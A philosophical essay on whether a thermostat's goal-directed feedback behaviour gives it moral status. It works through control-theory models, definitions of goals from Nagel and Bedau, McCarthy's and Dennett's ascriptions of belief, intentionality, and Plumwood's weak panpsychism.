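# Why a thermostat's goal-directed behaviour does not by itself give it moral status, and the question of panpsychism

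## What a thermostat does and what moral status is

A thing has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that people can wrong it. Nearly everyone grants moral status to human beings, most people grant some to dogs, and hardly anyone grants it to a thermostat. Yet the thermostat is an awkward case for moral theory because it maintains a certain state and corrects departures from it. Biocentrists, who hold that all living things have moral status whether or not they feel anything, argue from much the same behaviour in trees and fungi. Their critics answer that this argument would also cover machines, and perhaps rocks. Panpsychism, the view that the fundamental physical things have experience, raises a similar worry, since thermostats and rocks are made of the same fundamental things as people.

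### How a thermostat holds a room at 20 °C

A room thermostat is part of a loop. In older models, its sensor is a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. The bending strip opens or closes a switch, which turns a heater on or off. The heater warms the room, and the room's air warms the strip. Somebody has chosen the set point, the temperature the device is meant to keep, which here is 20 °C.

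If a thermostat set to 20 °C turned the heater on and off at exactly that temperature, the heater would switch constantly, so designers leave a gap between the two thresholds. *Model Predictive Control of Discrete-Continuous Energy Systems via Generalized Disjunctive Programming* (2020) gives the usual rule. The heater starts when the temperature drops below r − γ and stops when it rises above r + γ, where r is the set point and γ is half the width of the gap. With r = 20 and γ = 0.5, the heater starts below 19.5 °C and stops above 20.5 °C. Between those temperatures it stays on or off, as it was. At 20 °C the heater may therefore be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last.

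The lecture notes *Hybrid automata* model the cycle with two equations. The temperature T changes at the rate −0.1T when the heater is off and −0.1T + 5 when it is on. If T is in degrees Celsius, time is in hours and the outside air is at 0 °C, the room loses heat at a rate of 10% of its temperature difference from the outside air per hour, and the heater adds 5 °C per hour. With the heater off, the room cools from 20.5 °C to 19.5 °C in ln(20.5/19.5)/0.1 ≈ 0.5 hours. The heater then comes on and warms the room back to 20.5 °C in ln(30.5/29.5)/0.1 ≈ 0.33 hours. If it stayed on, the room would approach 50 °C, where heat loss equals the heat supplied. In each cycle, the heater is therefore off for about 30 minutes and on for about 20.

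Now somebody opens a window. Suppose the room loses heat twice as fast with the window ajar and three times as fast with it wide open.

| Window | Heater on | Heater off | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 19.5 to 20.5 °C |
| Ajar | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 19.5 to 20.5 °C |
| Wide open | without a break | never | sinks towards 16.7 °C |

With the window ajar, the thermostat makes up for the lost heat by running the heater for 80 per cent of the time instead of 40. With the window wide open, the heater runs continuously but is too weak, and the room settles more than three degrees below the set point.

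If a timer replaces the thermostat and runs the same heater for twenty minutes in every fifty, the room stays at about 20 °C with the window shut, as before, but sinks to about 10 °C with the window ajar, because the room's temperature has no effect on the heater. With a thermostat it does, through what engineers call negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the set point drives a correction that shrinks the gap. Here, a goal-directed system means one that tends to reach or keep a certain state and makes up for disturbances. The thermostat fits this description, but on a loose reading so does a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, so the exact definition needs some care.

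A thermostat controls only the temperature at its own sensor. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes what happened after one of its authors had new ovens installed on the other side of the wall from the thermostat. When dinner is baking on a cold day, the ovens warm the sensor, so the furnace stays off and the author freezes in the study. The thermostat is working as it should, and if anything has gone badly, it has gone badly for the person in the study.

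### Mattering for one's own sake

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entity has moral status exactly when it or its interests count morally, at least a little, for its own sake, and others can therefore wrong it. Philosophers call such an entity a moral patient. A dog is an everyday example. Someone who kicks a dog for fun wrongs the dog, whoever owns it. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, contrast moral patients with a wheelchair, which may matter a great deal, but only because it helps its user to flourish. A tenant who rips the thermostat off the wall in January wrongs the landlord who owns it and the flatmate who goes cold. To say that the thermostat has moral status is to say that the tenant wrongs the thermostat too.

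How wrong an act is does not by itself show the moral status of the thing it is done to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a parent who kills their own child, which may be worse than killing a stranger's child even though the two children have the same moral status. Similarly, sabotaging the thermostat of an incubator with a newborn inside would be monstrous because of the danger to the newborn, so its wrongness is no evidence that thermostats have moral status.

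Moral status may also come in degrees. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers distinguishes full moral status, which ordinary humans have, from partial moral status, which a being has if it matters for its own sake to any extent. The claim that a thermostat has no moral status therefore means that it does not matter for its own sake at all.

The features a thermostat is usually said to lack are mental, such as experience and valence. A thing has experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that thing. There is something it is like to taste coffee but, as far as anyone can tell, nothing it is like to be the cup. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. A toothache has negative valence, a warm bath has positive valence, and the sight of a grey wall may have little or none.

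Sentience is the capacity for experiences with valence. A cat that suffers when a door shuts on its tail and enjoys lying in the sun is sentient. Chalmers notes that writers use the word sometimes for consciousness in general, sometimes for the capacity for pleasure and suffering, and sometimes for mere responsiveness to the surroundings, with or without consciousness. In that last sense a thermostat is sentient because it responds to temperature, so adopting that sense would settle the debate by definition.

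Something has an interest in how things go if it can itself be made better or worse off. Having an interest in something differs from taking an interest in it. Smokers arguably have an interest in quitting even if they do not care to. Trees take an interest in nothing, but on some views they may still be better off for being watered. Parisa Moosavi's *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* uses the word in this minimal sense, which does not presuppose a mind. It also gives a reason for caution about ascribing interests to tools. When people say that handwashing is good for a chef's knife, they typically mean that it is good for the knife's functioning.

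A panpsychist may hold that the electrons in a teaspoon have some extremely simple form of experience. It does not follow that the teaspoon itself has any experience, just as a crowd of people who each have a headache does not have a headache of its own.

A reductio is an argument that rejects a claim because it leads to an unacceptable conclusion. For example, the claim that everything natural is safe to eat must be false, because it implies that death cap mushrooms, which are deadly, are safe to eat. In 1994 the philosopher Frederik Kaufman applied this kind of argument to trees. He argued that anyone who grants interests and a moral claim to trees, which feel nothing, must grant them to machines too. He concluded that a thing must be able to have preferences in order to have interests. In *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value*, Robin Attfield replied that having preferences is enough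 for having interests but not necessary. A reductio works only if its conclusion should be rejected, and some philosophers do not reject this one. Moosavi reports that John Basl holds that if organisms without feeling have interests because of their functional organisation, then artifacts have them too, and that we should accept this result.

### Not sufficient and not there

The statement that a thermostat's goal-seeking gives it no moral status could mean either that goal-directedness is not enough for moral status or that thermostats have no moral status. People often confuse these claims, perhaps because they believe both, but the first does not imply the second. Wearing a white coat is not enough to make someone a doctor, but a person wearing one may still be a doctor.

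Suppose that panpsychism were true, that a thermostat as a whole had some experience as a result, and that any experience conferred moral status. Thermostats would then have moral status, but goal-directed behaviour would still not be enough for it, because the thermostat's status would come from its experience and not from its set point. An unplugged thermostat would presumably have the same moral status as a working one, and so might a lump of the same metal and plastic.

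If thermostats pursue goals and have no moral status, then pursuing goals is not enough for moral status. Hence it takes more evidence to show that thermostats have no moral status than to show that goal-directedness is insufficient. The most common argument for insufficiency is simply to point to a thermostat. This argument relies on the stronger claim that thermostats have no moral status, so it will not persuade somebody who is seriously unsure whether they do.

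Even if goal-directed behaviour is not enough by itself for moral status, it could still matter in combination with something else. Chalmers imagines conscious beings who feel neither pleasure nor pain but still have projects they judge important. He has the intuition that such desires suffice for moral status in a conscious creature, but he does not have that intuition about a creature without consciousness. On this view, pursuing goals does contribute to moral status, but the thermostat would lack the consciousness that is also needed.

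Having no moral status is different from having a status that never makes a practical difference. In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, Basl assumes for the sake of argument that machines have a welfare based on "teleo interests", which a thing has because its parts work towards certain ends. He then argues that people's legitimate psychological interests always take precedence over these. For example, he thinks it is permissible to grow and then destroy a million trees in an experiment on the origins of plant life, however many teleo interests this frustrates, if the experiment has no bad side effects. He concludes that, for all practical purposes, present machines either are not moral patients or are ones that nobody need care about for their own sake. Which of these is true makes no difference to someone deciding whether to throw out a thermostat, but they are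 different answers to the question of whether it has moral status.

### The case for the thermostat

The blogger jackmastermind, in *Complexity is a cop-out*, who leans towards the view that welfare consists in satisfied preferences, asks whether it is wrong to leave the windows open in winter, given that this runs against the thermostat's "preference". The post anticipates the reply that a thermostat is too simple to count, and its title is a verdict on that reply. Spelled out, the reasoning behind the question goes like this:

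1. A thermostat pursues a goal. It keeps the room near 20 °C and makes up for disturbances.
2. Events can thwart anything that pursues a goal.
3. An event that thwarts a thing harms it.
4. So events can harm a thermostat.
5. Anything that events can harm has at least some moral status.
6. So a thermostat has at least some moral status.

Each premise has some appeal, and philosophers defend claims close to the more contentious ones. The wide-open window illustrates step 2, since it keeps the room below 17 °C however long the heater runs. Step 3 resembles what Moosavi calls the Function Argument, which biocentrists use to defend the interests of plants. According to this argument, the parts of an organism work towards its survival and reproduction, so some things are good or bad for it regardless of what humans want. Step 5, that whatever can benefit or suffer harm deserves some degree of moral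 concern, appears in an argument that Andreas Mogensen, a moral philosopher at Oxford, set out on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Mogensen combined it with the idea that beings fare better when they get what they want, and with the possibility that something could want things without being conscious. He added that he does not quite accept the argument in this bare form. Moosavi denies that having interests is enough for moral status, and considers it at best a necessary condition.

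Step 1 depends on what counts as a goal. We can test a definition by applying it to marbles, pendulums and rocks. A loose definition makes the step easy to accept but also attributes goals to many other things, while a strict one might exclude the thermostat. The same cases bear on step 2, because "thwart" could mean more than "prevent". A pebble can stop a rolling marble without obviously thwarting it.

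The argument depends mostly on step 3, which requires moral reasoning about what a goal-seeker would need in order to have something at stake. If it would need experience, the next question is what theories of consciousness imply about systems with one or two parts. Some of these theories are based on what a system does, while integrated information theory calculates a quantity from the system's causal structure. Panpsychism is also relevant, because it might imply that a thermostat gets experience from its basic constituents. Experiments on regulation that people carry out without feeling it matter too, because they test whether a creature capable of experience can correct an error without experiencing anything.

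Step 5 is again a matter for moral argument, including argument about what would follow for ethics if panpsychism were true. Surveys of which things people think have minds are less directly relevant to it. They help explain why most readers are sure that step 6 is false, and anyone who treats the argument as a reductio relies on that certainty.

The numbered argument applies to a rock only if a goal is defined loosely enough for the rock to have one, such as staying where it is. A panpsychist argument would skip steps 1 and 2 and start from experience instead of goals, and a rock has about as many electrons as a thermostat of similar weight.

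## Marbles, pendulums and rocks as tests of what counts as a goal

The argument for a thermostat's moral status begins with the claim that it pursues a goal. A woodpecker hunting for grubs clearly has a goal, and a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl clearly does not. The thermostat falls somewhere between them, and philosophers have found it hard to define a goal in a way that includes the thermostat but excludes the marble.

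### Purpose as negative feedback

An early attempt, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), classified behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs, without examining its internal workings. It defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that by this definition a motionless object behaves whenever the things around it move, so a boulder in a stream would count as behaving.

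Rosenblueth and his co-authors then defined three successively narrower classes of behaviour. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because the wind carries it. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where the goal is a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological (from the Greek *telos*, an end) if negative feedback controls it.

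Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague. They kept the idea of purpose because of voluntary action: someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to their mouth, not which muscles to contract. They also denied that every machine has a purpose of its own. Designers build a roulette wheel to favour no outcome. A clock serves a purpose, but its hands move towards no final position. A gun can also serve a purpose, but it can equally well fire at random. They thought a torpedo that homes in on its target does have a purpose of its own, because seeking the target is part of how it works.

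On this scheme the thermostat is a clear but crude case of feedback. A simple thermostat reacts only to the current temperature, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. Feedback can even make a system miss its goal. The three authors describe a machine that steers towards a moving light, overshoots, corrects too strongly and swings in ever wider arcs. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they raise a glass to their lips.

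The requirement of active behaviour excludes rocks and marbles, which do not power their own movements. But a creature's purposes do not seem to depend on where its energy comes from. If they did, an albatross soaring towards a shoal of fish would have no purpose until it flapped its wings. A thermostat without its heater would also count as passive, because it is just a strip and a switch controlling energy that stays outside it. Without the energy requirement, negative feedback alone has to determine which behaviour is goal-directed, and it is less obvious that a marble lacks negative feedback.

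### The marble's equation

Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, took up the cybernetic approach in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and again in lectures in 1977. Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes Nagel's two signs of a goal-directed system. Its behaviour is plastic, meaning that it can reach the goal state by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent, meaning that, within limits, it adjusts to whatever threatens to keep it from that state. Nagel's example was the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and the muscles adjust how fast they release it.

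Now put a marble in a bowl of thick oil, x centimetres to one side of the lowest point. Near the bottom, the slope of the bowl grows in proportion to x, so gravity's sideways pull does too. In thick oil the marble's speed is proportional to the force on it. Hence

dx/dt = −kx, which gives x(t) = x₀e^(−kt),

where x₀ is the starting position and k depends on the bowl, the marble and the oil. Let k be 0.5 per second. After six seconds, a marble released 4 cm to the left is 0.2 cm from the bottom, and one released 3 cm to the right is 0.15 cm from it. That is plasticity. If a steady current in the oil would by itself carry the marble along at 1 cm per second, the marble settles 2 cm off centre, where the pull back equals the push, and it returns when the current stops. That is persistence, within limits set by the rim.

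For comparison, take a thermostat that turns the heater up and down smoothly. In the model of the previous section, the room loses heat at 0.1T degrees per hour, so a heater that supplies 2 degrees per hour holds it at 20 °C. Let the thermostat make the heater supply 2 + g(20 − T), where g measures how strongly it responds to a gap. If y is the difference between the room's temperature and 20 °C, then

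dy/dt = −0.1(20 + y) + 2 − gy = −(0.1 + g)y.

This is the marble's equation with 0.1 + g in place of k. With g = 1.8 and the window ajar, which doubles the heat loss, the room settles at 19 °C, slightly off its target, like the marble in the current. An on-off thermostat follows a more jagged curve, and a marble in a dry bowl oscillates, but Bedau notes that the approach requires only that a system move towards its goal or oscillate around it.

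Setting g to zero removes the thermostat and leaves a heater that runs regardless of the temperature, as it did on the timer. The equation becomes dy/dt = −0.1y. The room still drifts back to 20 °C after someone airs it, but the gap halves in about seven hours instead of 22 minutes. The thermostat greatly speeds up a return that would happen without it.

Rocks pass as well, if we choose the right state. A rock on flat ground has no favoured position, so if someone kicks it, it stays where it lands. But a sun-warmed rock cools towards the temperature of the air, and its surplus heat follows the marble's equation. A rock also springs back into shape after a slight squeeze.

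Nagel's signs also give odd results for broken machines. If a thermostat's switch sticks and the heater stays on, the room approaches 50 °C and returns there after any small disturbance. By these signs, the broken system has the goal of keeping the room at 50 °C. Bedau makes the general point that malfunctioning systems count as directed to the wrong goal.

### Six attempts to keep the pendulum out

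Many systems settle into a steady state and return to it, but only some of them seem to have goals. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. Nagel wrote that if every such system counted as goal-directed, the term would apply to "well nigh all processes" and so would be superfluous. Patrick Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, recalls that Nagel had also wondered whether the distinction between systems with and without goals has an objective basis. Before Newton, people thought that falling bodies and rising smoke were heading for their natural places, and better physics changed the classification.

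Bedau gives three reasons against the view that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it keeps. The view implies that there would be no goal-directed systems without human beings. It also implies that undiscovered forms of life have no goals, since nobody takes an interest in them. Finally, somebody might care very much whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl, but that would not give the marble a goal.

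Nagel's remedy was to require that independent variables govern the system. Bedau works through six conditions, S1 to S6, some from Nagel and others that a defender might try.

S1 requires at least two independent variables. An ideal pendulum fails because gravity alone governs it. A pendulum hung from a rubber band satisfies S1, because the band's length changes with the local temperature. So does one hung from a balloon, because the pull of gravity varies with altitude, which depends on air pressure. Neither change gives the pendulum a goal. Most real pendulums satisfy S1 anyway, because air resistance and other factors affect them.

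S2 requires two independent forces that restore the goal state. This excludes the rubber and balloon pendulums, in which only gravity brings the bob back, and includes the kidneys and muscles. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, where gravity and magnetism both pull the bob to the bottom. S2 also has trouble with thermostats. A heater only warms a cold room, so an overheated room recovers by losing heat through the walls. Whether the system has two restoring forces then depends on whether the walls supply one, which seems irrelevant to whether the system has a goal.

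S3 adds that the two restoring forces must be coordinated. Gravity and the magnet are not, so the magnetic pendulum does not satisfy S3. But neither do the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the concentration of water in the blood, not to the other. Bedau also says that certain complicated equilibrium systems do satisfy S3, so it is too broad as well as too narrow.

S4 requires the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones. In a pendulum they are not, since a harder push meets a harder pull back. But a good regulator also makes its restoring force depend on the disturbance. The thermostat in the earlier example ran the heater for longer once the window was ajar, and a thermostat that satisfied S4 would be faulty because it could not make this adjustment.

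S5 repairs this by ignoring any balance that the system itself brings about. Nagel's example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If the governor is detached, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. No law of nature links the two, so the link comes from the assembled machine. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, because without the sides of the bowl, a push on the marble would meet no opposing pull. The bowl's shape brings about the balance, just as the governor's linkage does.

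S6 requires that the causal connection between disturbance and restoration not be simple and direct. A woodpecker that loses one grub and finds another meets this condition, but so does a pendulum that Bedau imagines. It hangs from a balloon, and its steel bob swings on a rubber band above an electromagnet. He then suspends it from the bob of a second pendulum, moves everything into a gravity-free chamber, powers the magnet from a distant waterfall, and makes the temperature of the rubber band depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connections are now very indirect, but the device is still a pendulum. By S6 it would have a better claim to a goal than a thermostat does.

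The case against S1 to S6 rests on judgements about examples. Someone could in principle insist that the contraption over the magnet has acquired a goal, though few will want to. A more serious gap is that Bedau's argument is aimed at definitions by behaviour. In a note he mentions definitions by internal structure, such as feedback loops, but says only that analogous conclusions apply to them. Yet a thermostat has a part that measures how far the room is from the set temperature, and none of his pendulums has a comparable part for the bob's distance from its resting point.

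### A benefit to something

Bedau's own explanation is that the marble lacks a goal because returning to the bottom need not be good for anything. The woodpecker's search and a mammal's temperature regulation are good for the animals themselves, and a steam engine's governor is good for the engine's users.

Bedau tests the idea by adding a benefit without changing how the marble moves. In one case, a creature's sense of balance depends on a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. In another, people set a bowl with a marble in it on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. In both cases the marble now has a function and belongs to a system with a goal, whether that is the creature keeping its balance or the people taking their measurement. Bedau argues that the larger and more complicated system does not explain the difference, because a marble-like part could sit inside a complicated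 solar system with many moons and rings where nothing has a goal.

He treats the benefit only as a rough necessary condition, since it may be enough that an appropriate person believed or intended the behaviour to be of value. On his account, something is good for Y only if it promotes interests that Y has of its own, whatever value third parties place on Y. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, although the whirlpool would vanish without it. He thinks that people, animals and plants have interests and that sticks, stones and specks of dust do not, but he does not explain why, beyond noting that the view is widely shared.

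The thermostat seems to have a goal on Bedau's account only because the people in the flat are better off at 20 °C. To be better off itself, it would need interests of its own, and keeping itself in working order would not give it any. If the heating happened to protect the thermostat from frost that would crack its casing, the thermostat would help to keep itself in existence, but the whirlpool does the same by drawing in water. Bedau's account also makes the goal depend on things outside the device. The same thermostat, keeping an abandoned house at 20 °C, would have a goal only because of what someone once intended. Bedau accepts this sort of result, since he concludes that a system's internal workings do not settle whether it has a goal.

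If Bedau is right that a goal requires a benefit to something, the argument from goals to interests faces a problem. If the householder is the beneficiary, opening the window frustrates the householder's interests, so the harm in step 3 of the numbered argument is to the householder and not the thermostat. If the thermostat is the beneficiary, the argument assumes what it was meant to show, that the thermostat has interests. A biocentrist can still argue for the interests of trees, which Bedau grants, but would need a reason other than the fact that trees pursue goals.

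A drawback of Bedau's account is that we cannot find out whether a thing has a goal without first finding out whether anything benefits, or whether someone thought it would. Engineers can tell a guided missile from an unguided one without asking about benefit.

### The planet and the torpedo

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote on life and technology, attacked the 1943 definition in a 1953 critique of cybernetics. One contrast in it shows the difference the engineers have in mind. The sun's pull itself bends a planet's path, whereas a torpedo chasing a ship picks up a signal from the ship and turns using its own motor and rudder.

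A thermostat is like the torpedo. A steel strip weighing a gram takes up about half a joule as it warms by one degree, while a two-kilowatt heater gives out 2.4 million joules in twenty minutes. The heat in the strip is far too little to warm the room and serves only to throw a switch. The equation for the room, dy/dt = −0.1y − gy, contains both kinds of influence. The term −0.1y is heat leaking out through the walls, which works like the sun's pull. The term −gy exists only because a sensor responds to the temperature and a heater responds to the sensor. Cutting the wire between the sensor and the heater would remove −gy, but the marble's response to gravity does not depend on any link that could be cut in this way.

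Signals can also mislead. A decoy that makes the right noise will draw the torpedo away, much as the new ovens misled the thermostat on the other side of their wall. Nothing can mislead a planet this way, because anything that bends its path as the sun does really is pulling it. A magnet under the bowl moves the place where the marble comes to rest, but it does not give the marble false information about where the bottom is.

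Requiring a goal to involve steering by a signal separates thermostats from rocks more cleanly than any of Bedau's six conditions. A warm rock cools because the air carries off its heat, and no part of the rock registers the difference and sets off a correction. It doesn't matter that the rock's temperature follows the same curve as the room's. If goals do require steering by a signal, a thermostat can have a goal without rocks having goals too.

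A mousetrap releases its spring at a tiny touch, and a skier's weight can set off an avalanche, so releasing a large store of energy in response to a small cause is not enough to give a system a goal. Requiring a feedback loop as well excludes both cases, but it does not settle whose goal the loop serves. A homing torpedo, for example, uses feedback to sink ships for a navy. Hans Jonas held that such a machine serves a purpose without having one, and he traced the difference to the needs of living things.

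A signal does at least give "thwart" a clear meaning in step 2 of the argument. When a window is wide open, the sensor keeps registering that the room is below the set temperature, and the heater runs all night without correcting it. A pebble stopping a marble involves no failed correction of this kind. The signal does not show whether the failure is bad for the thermostat.

### Three beliefs and a want

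Another way to give the thermostat a stake is to say that it wants the room warm. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", came close to saying so. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) considers a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribes to it three beliefs (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK). He ascribes to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it believes.

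McCarthy concedes that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he is partly trying to provoke. But he thinks doing so is legitimate, because it expresses what is known about the system's state. Thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways can be described as having the same three beliefs. Talking about beliefs also helps with repairs. When the upstairs of his house was too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. It turned out that neither was mistaken and a valve had stuck.

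McCarthy's criteria include economy: if two ascriptions account for the same behaviour, the one with fewer beliefs is better. He notes that this rules out beliefs for stones that do not change or behave. It is less clear that it rules them out for the marble, which moves and could be said to believe that it is too far left, too far right or in the middle. Economy favours explaining the marble by gravity alone, but a bending strip explains a single thermostat nearly as well. McCarthy's best answer would be that a variety of mechanisms share the thermostat's three beliefs.

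The philosopher John Searle later recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had and getting the three beliefs in reply (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air*, 2024). Searle called it his favourite among the exaggerated claims made for computers. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives his main response. He thinks people are speaking metaphorically when they say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, or that a door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell. In his view, people naturally describe tools in terms of human purposes because tools are extensions of those purposes. He thinks a car or an adding machine literally understands nothing, not even a little. He takes it as a starting point for any study of the mind that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that implies otherwise is false.

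Searle's explanation of the metaphor fits Bedau's account of goals, since both trace the thermostat's apparent aim to the people who use it. His use of the thermostat as a refutation is weaker, because it will persuade only those who are already more certain about thermostats than about any theory of belief, though most people are.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett agrees with McCarthy that the thermostat is a legitimate case, but for a different reason. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its materials. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want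 in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, being a believer is simply being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously".

Dennett's strategy of predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires works on people and dogs, and less well on clams. It works on a thermostat, which will turn off the boiler once it believes the room has reached the desired temperature. It even works on lightning, which an electrician once told Dennett always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second best.

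If the strategy only had to give correct predictions, a rock would pass the test. We could say that the rock wants above all to stay where it is and believes it is already there. The strategy would then predict that it stays put, and it does. Dennett raises a similar case, a lectern that desires to remain at the centre of the civilised world. He answers that the strategy gives no predictions about the lectern that people did not already have. It gives a great many new predictions about a chess computer, and the thermostat is close to the lectern's end of the scale. Dennett sees no magic moment at which a thermostat, improved step by step, would begin to really represent the world.

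In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett adds a restriction he calls the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, and no single chemical or physiological explanation covers all of these episodes and nothing else. They are united by the fact that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A simple thermostat fails this test, because one mechanism accounts for everything it does. Bennett's condition concerns the behaviour of one creature, so it would not help McCarthy to point out again that no single mechanism is common to all thermostats.

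These views support different conclusions about what happens when someone frustrates the thermostat's "preference" by opening the window. On McCarthy's and Dennett's views, the thermostat wants something, but saying so is a compact description of its state or a way of predicting what it will do. The boiler will stay on, and this sort of wanting implies nothing more. To show that opening the window harms the thermostat, one would have to show that this kind of wanting matters to the thermostat.

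### Aboutness in glass and gold

Perhaps real wants and beliefs have some special feature that a thermostat's states lack. Many philosophers have thought that this feature is intentionality, which means being about something, as a fear of lions is about lions. In 1874 Franz Brentano claimed that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object in this way and that no physical phenomenon is.

Martin and Pfeifer (1986), in *Intentionality and the non-psychological*, argue that the usual accounts of intentionality also fit the causal dispositions of lifeless things. A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve in water. Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, tabulates the five marks of intentionality that Martin and Pfeifer collected, with their examples of each. For instance, we can describe Jake's fear of lions only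 by mentioning lions, even if none are near him. Similarly, we can describe a substance's solubility in aqua regia, an acid mixture that dissolves gold, only by mentioning aqua regia, even if there is none nearby. Another mark is vagueness. A man must have some particular height, but we can think of him without thinking of him as having any particular height. In the same way, any actual vat of aqua regia is in a particular place, but a substance can be soluble in aqua regia without being soluble in it at one place in particular.

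On these accounts a thermostat's setting is about 20 °C, even in a room that never reaches it. But gold's solubility is about aqua regia in the same sense, and since every physical thing has dispositions, a rock that would crack in a hard frost is no worse off. Martin and Pfeifer describe the result as "a quick road to panpsychism" and treat it as a reductio of the accounts:

1. If a state has the usual marks of aboutness, it is mental.
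2. The dispositions of lifeless objects have those marks.
3. So lifeless objects have mental states.
4. They do not.
5. So the usual marks do not pick out the mental.

Place accepts step 2 for the marks he considers important, but rejects step 1 because he gives up Brentano's assumption that intentionality belongs only to minds. He keeps the word "intentionality" for what those marks describe, and thinks it is the mark of all dispositions, mental and physical. Mumford (1999), in *Intentionality and the physical*, thinks that calling physical dispositions intentional still suggests panpsychism, and that a functionalist account of dispositions has the same advantages without that danger. All of them want to avoid the conclusion that rocks have minds. A convinced panpsychist might not, but would gain little from this argument anyway, because it concerns aboutness, not whether there is anything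 it is like to be a rock.

Place also tested the five marks on a pair of sentences, "Joe wants to eat an apple" and "The pane of glass is liable to break". One mark fitted only the sentence about Joe. If the red apple on the left is the apple Jane picked, Joe may still want to eat the red apple on the left without wanting to eat the apple Jane picked, because he does not know that they are the same apple. Place tried repeatedly to construct a parallel for the glass and failed.

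That result would suit anyone who wants to exclude glass, rocks and thermostats but include people. But Place takes this mark to be a feature of reports of what people say or might say, and he notes that it leaves out the wants of animals and infants that have no language. Since this test of wanting excludes hungry babies as well as thermostats, it cannot determine who can be wronged.

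## What a goal-seeker would need in order to have something at stake

If having a goal means steering by a signal, then a thermostat has a goal, and a window left open on a cold night thwarts it. Step 3 of the argument for the thermostat's moral status is that an event harms anything whose goal it thwarts. Anyone who rejects this step needs to explain what else a thermostat would need before a cold room could be bad for it.

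### Accepting the machines

If pursuing a goal were enough for moral status, and goals required steering by a signal, then thermostats, homing torpedoes and the float valves that refill toilet cisterns would all have moral status. If goals required only Nagel's signs, plasticity and persistence, then marbles would have it too, as would rivers, which reach the sea from many starting points and flow round fallen trees. Most people find this absurd and conclude that pursuing a goal is not enough.

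Someone who wants to keep the link between goals and moral status could instead define goals more narrowly. Requiring a signal excludes marbles and rivers but not thermostats. Bedau's benefit condition could exclude thermostats too, but to apply it we would first need to know what can benefit, which is the question here.

The remaining option is to accept that machines have moral status. The philosopher Val Plumwood did so in 1993, defending what she called weak panpsychism. *Weak Panpsychism and Environmental Ethics* (Andrews, 1998) sets out and criticises her view. Plumwood claimed that the mark of mind is intentionality, that goal-directedness is one kind of intentionality, and that intentionality occurs throughout nature. She did not claim that consciousness does. She ascribed intentionality to trees, rivers, stones and mountains, which have a history, a direction and a potential for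 change. She welcomed the step from intentionality to panpsychism that Martin and Pfeifer had treated as a reductio. She also included machines in the moral community, because she thought that excluding them would replace the old division between reason and nature with a new one between the organic and the mechanical.

Andrews replies that drawing a boundary is wrong only if it excludes something that ought to be included. Plumwood's view has a boundary too, since it excludes Coke bottles and cupboards even if it includes computers and tractors. He also objects that we learn nothing new about a mountain by calling the forces that shape it intentional. He compares this to telling a follower of Descartes, who believes that chickens are automata, that chickens deserve moral concern because automatism is a kind of soul activity.

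The charge of relabelling is stronger against mountains than against thermostats. A thermostat has a set point that an engineer can find by taking it apart, and a mountain has nothing equivalent. Against machines, Andrews relies on cases where we must choose between saving a person and saving a machine, however sophisticated. He thinks we always know that we should save the person, and that any regret about the machine reflects its beauty or usefulness. But these cases show only that people matter more than machines. Most of us would save a child before a dog, even though dogs have moral status.

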